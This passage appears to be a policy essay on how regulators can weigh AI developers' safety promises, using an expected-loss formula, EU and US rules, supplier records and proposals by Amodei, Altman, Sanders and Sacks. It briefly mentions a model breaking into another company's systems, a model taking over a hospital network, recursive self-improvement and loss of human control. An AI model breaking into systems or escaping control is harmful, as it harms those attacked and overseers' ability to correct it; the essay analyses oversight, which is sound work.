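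The Commission's powers are the strongest. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The fines apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as to refusals. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It would then control both the test and the report, though it would still need to make sure that the developer had handed over the right model.

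The FTC, which opened a probe of AI developers in 2026, enforces a general ban on deceiving consumers, so a developer's broken promise can be illegal even if no AI law required the promise. The FTC would have to prove that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. A promise about a product's safety is more likely to meet that test than a promise to pause research.

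What a regulator learns from a binding request depends on how the request is worded. If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 10 July for every case in which a model had broken into another company, the company could honestly have reported no known cases like the Hugging Face attack, which had not yet happened. A request for every security alert since 1 May connected with a model test, and for what staff did about each one, would have produced the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The second request is better because it doesn't depend on how the company classifies an event.

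Regulators also can't learn from documents what nobody wrote down, and a company may write less once it expects them to read everything. Retention rules help a little. Developers in California and New York must keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, so an investigator who doubts a redaction can check the original.

### What suppliers know

A developer can keep its plans private, but it needs chips, buildings and electricity to train a frontier model, and it buys most of these from suppliers. The suppliers' records can help a regulator work out who can train a large model.

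In California and New York, a developer has to report critical incidents once it has used more than 10^26 calculations on a model, even if its revenue is below the $500 million at which the heavier duties begin. Suppose a company rents 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. Together they would perform 4 × 10^19 a second and reach the threshold in about 29 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the cluster would draw about 140 megawatts throughout. An electricity company would notice a customer of that size. Outsiders can also estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, without anyone's permission.

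The same records could help check Anthropic's promise not to start pre-training its next model before January. Chips that train one model together work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, while chips that serve customers are busiest when the customers are awake. The difference is not always clear, because some operators smooth out the swings to protect the grid. Anthropic also rents computing power from several companies, and a regulator would need records from all of them because the training could be happening at any of their data centres.

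Suppliers' records can confirm or refute a developer's claims about spending, which a regulator would otherwise have to take on trust. They don't show what a model can do or how carefully the developer trained it. In January 2024 the FTC used its Section 6(b) power to demand information from Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI about the first three companies' partnerships with the two developers. Its staff report a year later described how the partners required the developers to spend much of the money they received on the partners' own cloud services.

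A supplier that owns part of a developer may not be a neutral source of evidence about it. Amazon and Google both provide Anthropic with computing power and own shares in it, so a regulator that wants to check their figures should also ask the electricity companies.

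## How should a regulator weigh the two in one decision?

A regulator may have good test results, a doubtful promise and some electricity bills, and still have to decide whether a developer may release its model. Legislators have already made part of this choice in the European Union's AI Act. The provider's stated intention largely determines which rules apply to most AI systems, while capability determines which rules apply to general-purpose models.

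### Intended purpose and capability in the AI Act

The Act sets heavy requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for a listed sensitive use, such as choosing between job applicants or marking exams. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A program that ranks documents is not high-risk if a company sells it to historians, but the same program is high-risk if the company advertises it for ranking job applications.

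Relying on the provider's statement requires less trust than it seems to. The statement is public, and it affects what customers do with the product. A company would also struggle to sell a hiring tool without mentioning hiring. If a customer uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, the customer takes on the provider's duties.

The provider of a high-risk system also has to manage the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, the maker of a tool that suggests whom to interview should expect busy managers to reject all other applicants without reading their applications. But this duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk, and the historians' program stays outside the high-risk class even if its maker can guess that a few recruiters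 will buy it.

A provider can dispute the classification of a system with a listed purpose by arguing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system, and can't use this argument if the system profiles people. National authorities can reject the argument, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules.

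None of this would work for the models behind Claude or ChatGPT, which people use for thousands of purposes. The Act instead puts a general-purpose model in its top class, "systemic risk", if the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model meets this test once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also put a model in this class based on other evidence, such as benchmark scores or its reach among European businesses.

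A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that its model meets the capability condition. In the notification, it can also argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception, but it has to substantiate the argument, so test results are likely to help more than promises. If the Commission designates the model anyway, a developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months.

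Intended purpose is a sensible basis for rules when most of the harm comes from customers using a product as its maker suggests. Capability is a better basis when the harm comes from people acting against the maker's wishes, like the criminal in the hospital scenario, because no developer lists extortion as an intended purpose. But classification only determines which developers have duties. The regulator still needs a way to decide how much a developer's promise should count for a particular model.

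### How much is a promise worth?

The formula for one path to harm gave a yearly chance of harm. Multiplying that chance by the size of the loss turns it into an expected loss:

expected yearly loss = p × L × (1 − e × k)

Here p is the yearly probability of the harm without the safeguard (A × C in the earlier formula), L is the loss if the harm happens, e is the chance that the safeguard works if it is in place (B), and k is the probability that the developer keeps its promise (K). Suppose that p is 2%, L is $50 billion and e is 0.9. The expected loss is $0.1 billion a year if the developer is certain to keep its promise (k = 1), $0.55 billion if the odds are even (k = 0.5), and $1 billion if it is certain to break its promise (k = 0).

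If the regulator can tolerate $0.25 billion a year, the promise is enough only when k exceeds about 0.83. The starting estimate for a signed public pledge, 50% to 65%, is well below that. The invented costly act that raised the estimate to 86% would be barely enough.

Using verification to raise k from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut the expected loss by $0.36 billion a year. Improving the safeguard from 90% to 99% effective, with k still at 0.5, would cut it by only $0.045 billion. So when a promise is doubtful, the regulator gains more by making sure the filters stay on than by asking for better filters. The regulator could also justify spending a lot on checks, since $0.36 billion is about five times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August. But checks won't reduce the loss if an inspector finds the filters switched off and nobody can order the developer to restore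 them or withdraw the model.

With these figures, the decision depends on k only when p is between 0.5% and 5%. Below that range, the loss is tolerable without any safeguard, and above it, the loss is intolerable even if the developer is certain to keep its promise. A regulator with good evidence that p is 10% can therefore refuse the model without deciding whether Dario Amodei or Sam Altman means what he says.

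### Where the formula fails

The regulator will rarely have good evidence about p. If credible estimates run from 0.2% to 20% and k is 0.5, the expected loss could be anywhere from $55 million to $5.5 billion, and the right decision could be to allow the model's release without safeguards, to allow it with them, or to refuse it. David Sacks, who said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that fear of AI "is becoming a panic", would presumably choose an estimate near the bottom of the range, and Senator Bernie Sanders one near the top. No formula can settle that disagreement, so the law has to say who bears the burden of proof. For new medicines, the law puts it on the makers, who must show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

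Expected loss is also a poor guide when nobody could recover from the harm. It treats a 2% chance of losing $50 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 billion. That is roughly reasonable for a rich country, which can borrow and rebuild, but it makes no sense for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one such event in 30 years is about 45%. With a perfectly kept safeguard it is about 6%, which many people would still consider far too high. For irreversible harms, the regulator should therefore limit the yearly probability instead of the expected loss. If the limit were one in 1,000, this model would fail even with k at 1, because the safeguard leaves a yearly chance of two in 1,000.

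The formula also underestimates the expected loss if it uses an average k and k falls when p rises, as it may when a rival is ahead. The regulator should therefore use its estimate of k for the years when the safeguard matters most.

### No credit until someone has checked

The policy disagreement is largely about which value of k a regulator may use. The strictest rule sets k to zero until an independent party has verified the safeguard. This rule is easy to apply, and because it gives no credit for unverified promises, insincere developers gain nothing by making them, while sincere developers have a strong reason to invite inspectors.

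It also exaggerates the risk. If developers keep about half of their promises, treating every promise as worthless gives an expected loss of $1 billion when the best estimate is $0.55 billion. Some models that would have been safe enough would stay off the market, and people would lose any benefits from them. Also, no one can fully verify in advance a promise about an emergency, such as a promise to withdraw a model if it starts attacking other systems. The regulator could still require that promise from the developer without counting on it.

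The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, gives even less weight to intentions. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying an AI system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would also cover systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A company that broke the ban would face dissolution, and a person up to 20 years in prison.

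The bill described in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) would ban superintelligence. It would also stop work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules. Developers would then need the agency's approval to deploy their most advanced systems. The agency could consider verified safeguards when deciding whether to approve those systems, but no safeguard would exempt superintelligence from the ban.

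MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported his office's argument that developers had promised to pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, but that none had taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. That charge is harder to make against OpenAI, which says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. The better argument for the ban is that the loss would be irreversible and p is unknown. Someone who accepts both points would find no realistic keep probability high enough.

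The bill's main weakness is its definition. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said the release began the era of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human abilities in most fields, according to NDTV. Based on that description, a court might decide that a product already on sale matched human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The wording quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* is narrower and covers only AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Someone would still have to test whether a model meets that definition, and a model may have abilities that the test doesn't detect.

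The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections makes the bill less hopeless than it was in September, but its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. President Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so he would probably veto it.

### Credit that grows with verification and penalties

A more flexible regulator would give every promise some credit, and more if outsiders check it and the developer would lose a lot by breaking it. It could publish a scale in advance. The keep probabilities here are only illustrative, and the losses follow from the same example:

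| Support for the promise | k that the regulator uses | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement | 0.5 | $0.55 billion |
| A published framework, with small fines for violations | 0.65 | $0.42 billion |
| The same, plus one inspection by an outside evaluator | 0.75 | $0.33 billion |
| Continuing checks by an evaluator the regulator chose, plus large fines | 0.9 | $0.19 billion |

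Only the last row falls below the limit of $0.25 billion.

The size of the fine matters a great deal. Suppose a developer that cares only about money could earn an extra $20 million a year by switching off filters that annoy its customers. A fine deters it when the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds $20 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter it even if detection were certain, unless a court found more than 20 violations. The European Union's maximum, which is $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, would deter it even if the chance of detection were only 2%. If each law applied to the filters, a regulator could justify a higher k for a promise in the European Union than for the same promise in California.

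The drawback is that someone has to choose the numbers, and developers will lobby over each one. Officials who work with the same few companies for years may also start to score them more generously. Publishing the scale makes this easier to notice, but it also shows developers which gestures earn the most credit.

Most of Amodei's proposals of 30 November belong here. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets out the five principles that he wants Congress to apply to companies at or near the frontier:

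1. Developers would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model, before they use it internally and before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party it has authorised, would test and audit models. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society were unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would have access like an employee's.
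4. Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that had reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

The last of these would apply when a model crosses a capability threshold set by the agency. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable, but he prefers the safety standard, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The audits and embedded evaluators would give the regulator grounds for a higher k, and the power to block a model would give developers more to lose by breaking a promise.

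The waiting period works differently because it would bind sincere and insincere developers alike. Its purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. With a 90-day wait, a chain of models in which each helped build the next could grow by only about four models a year. Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the proposed waits too short and thinks nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He has a point, because limiting the number of models in the chain does not limit how much more capable each is than the last.

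In thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the principles but doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and he asks who would audit the reports. Anthropic offered a partial answer in June, when it published a regulatory framework alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, each large developer would hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators is meant to keep developers from shopping for the most lenient one. False statements would bring civil penalties.

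A public body that assigned evaluators could also respond to one of Sacks's complaints. He says that METR is not independent because it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A regulator doesn't have to decide whether he is right if it can send a different evaluator, or two that don't work together.

OpenAI's call for regulation in September also fits this policy. The company wanted independent assessment and mandatory rules based on what models can do, not on the size of the company that makes them. According to NDTV, it also wanted the rules to apply only to the few developers with the strongest models, and not to become a means of restricting open ones. The condition on open models conflicts with the principle of regulating by capability. A model that can take over a hospital network can do so whether or not its weights are public. If they are public, users can remove its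 refusals, so the keep probability for those refusals is close to zero. If open models are not yet capable enough to matter, as OpenAI could reply, a rule based on capability would not cover them and they would need no exemption.

### Regulating through the company's own plans

A regulator that doesn't know which safeguards work best can require each developer to work it out. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) distinguished rules that require companies to use a particular technology, achieve a result, or make a plan. They argued that planning rules are most useful when companies differ too much for one technical standard and the regulator can't easily measure results. Under one such rule, American seafood processors have to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each and keep records.

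Both conditions hold for AI, because developers' systems differ and a regulator can't judge them by counting catastrophes. Safety frameworks under California's SB 53 and the European code already work this way. But a company could write a good plan and then ignore it. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied factories in 14 American states that required plans for preventing pollution. These factories reduced toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, but the difference faded after about six years. Planning may therefore produce improvements at first, while easy ones are still available, so a regulator should not assume that k stays high.

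*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, explains how a regulator can treat companies that follow their plans differently from those that don't. The regulator begins with persuasion. If a company fails to cooperate, the regulator moves up a pyramid of warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence, and it moves back down when the company improves. Companies cooperate partly because they know they could lose their licence. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed that companies write their own rules, which the regulator would approve and then enforce. In this approach, the regulator uses a company's record to judge how likely it is to follow its plans.

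Gradual escalation depends on everyone surviving the first violation. If a restaurant breaks its hygiene plan, some customers fall ill and the inspector becomes stricter. If a developer drops the safeguard in the $50 billion example, the disaster might be the first sign of it. Gradual escalation therefore makes sense for late reports, missing records and near misses, but the regulator needs the strongest sanction from the start for the safeguard that prevents the disaster.

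The Altman–Brockman memo, also of 30 November, stays near the bottom of the pyramid. It sets out two principles for shared industry standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). One is to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, though these limits could rise as safety measures improve and human abilities grow. The other is to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers eight days before the memo to agree on measures of progress and on the monitoring each threshold would require.

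The memo is about how dangerous models may become (p in the formula) and how good the safeguards must be (e), and contains almost nothing that would affect k. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to promise the same. This stated intention has no penalty attached and doesn't specify what would count as surrendering control.

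Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished bill. But OpenAI's main reason for wanting common standards is to keep a cautious developer from losing ground to its rivals, and standards that nobody enforces wouldn't do that. The memo therefore makes a better case for law than for voluntary standards, and a legislator could ask OpenAI whether its September call for binding rules extends to these limits.

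### Leaving it to courts and customers

Sacks thinks that developers already have enough reason to be careful. In September he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, without waiting for Washington. In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous product liability, and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. On this view, self-interest keeps k high without a regulator. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced a delay, which gives his view some support.

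Liability lets the company, which knows most about its model, decide how careful to be, and a start-up that does no harm pays nothing. But it works less well for large harms. Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that companies take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or couldn't afford to pay for all the damage. In the $50 billion example, the safeguard prevents an expected $900 million of damage a year. If the developer expects courts to make it pay for only a fifth of that, because victims can't trace the attack or judges blame the hacker, it would spend at most $180 million a year on the safeguard to avoid paying damages. Even a very rich company couldn't pay for an epidemic that killed millions of people.

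Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. He wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees. Sacks had objected to an approval process that "supersedes product liability", so at least on this point he and Amodei disagree less than they seem to.

Sacks's advice to go ahead also assumes that no other company is close to Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier. If a careless third company is close behind, it could soon overtake them. He suggested that the two simply agree not to build superintelligence, and in the same post he dismissed their worry that antitrust law might prevent such an agreement. Their lawyers would probably want stronger legal assurance than his post.

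Sacks's objection about fixed costs is stronger. In October he warned that Anthropic's draft bill, which classed models trained with more than 10^25 calculations as frontier systems, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He returned to that threshold on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) noted that it is about a hundredth of the computing behind the leading models. A chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach it. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, that comes to about $21 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. If complying with the law then cost $20 million a year, a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on compliance, while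 a company with $50 billion would spend 0.04%.

This is a good argument against using training compute alone, as the European threshold does, but it is much weaker against a rule with a second condition. Anthropic's June framework would have covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending, which would exempt that start-up. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also proposed to review these thresholds every year and eventually replace compute with capability. A cheap screening test could then exempt most small developers from the expensive duties. A small company with a very dangerous model would remain a difficulty, and Sacks's argument about costs is not a reason to exempt it.

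| Proposal | What brings a developer under the rules | What a promise needs before it counts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Models at or near the frontier | Audits and embedded evaluators | An agency that can block training, internal use and release |
| Altman–Brockman memo | Capability thresholds, partly based on perplexity | A demonstration of adequate safeguards | Not specified |
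| OpenAI's September call | What its models can do | Independent assessment | The federal government |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Human-level or dangerous capabilities | Federal approval; for superintelligence, nothing is enough | A new federal agency and the courts |
| Sacks's alternative | Harm to someone, or unhappy customers | Whatever customers and juries require | Courts and the market |

### Making the decision

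Whichever policy a legislature prefers, the regulator can avoid many arguments about sincerity by taking the steps in a fixed order:

1. Set the tolerable loss before testing begins. For harms that nobody could reverse, set the highest tolerable probability instead.
2. Estimate the risk with no safeguards, using the cautious end of the range. If it is tolerable, allow the release and ignore the promises.
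3. Estimate it again as if every promise were certain to be kept. If it is still intolerable, refuse the release, however trustworthy the developer seems.
4. If the answer lies between these, count only the safeguards that someone independent has verified, and use the keep probability for a year when a rival is ahead. Allow the release if the model now passes.
5. If it fails, work out what keep probability would be enough, and make the missing checks and penalties conditions of the release.
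6. Repeat the calculation when someone finds a better way to use the model, when the developer changes its safety framework, or after a fixed period.

In the example of a 2% yearly chance of a $50 billion loss, we assume for simplicity that 2% is already the cautious estimate. The model fails without safeguards, because the expected loss is $1 billion a year, but passes if the safeguards are kept perfectly, which lowers the expected loss to $0.1 billion. The developer's promise to keep them therefore matters. The developer publicly pledges to keep its filters on, but nobody has checked the filters, so the model fails the fourth step.

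The regulator then needs k to be above 0.83, even in a year when the developer is losing customers to a rival. It could require the developer to let an assigned evaluator test the filters at any time, to give 30 days' notice before weakening them, and, if it switches them off, to pay a fine much larger than it could earn by doing so. It could also make permission to offer the model lapse automatically if the filters go off. This last condition helps most when the developer is under pressure, because dropping the filters to win customers would then mean openly breaking the law. If the regulator judges that these conditions bring k to 0.9, the expected loss falls to $0.19 billion and it can allow the release.

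The developer may refuse the conditions because it plans to drop the filters, or because it thinks inspectors would leak its secrets. In the second case, the regulator could offer stricter confidentiality rules. But if the regulator has no way to check the filters, it should refuse the release in both cases, because the expected loss remains above the limit.
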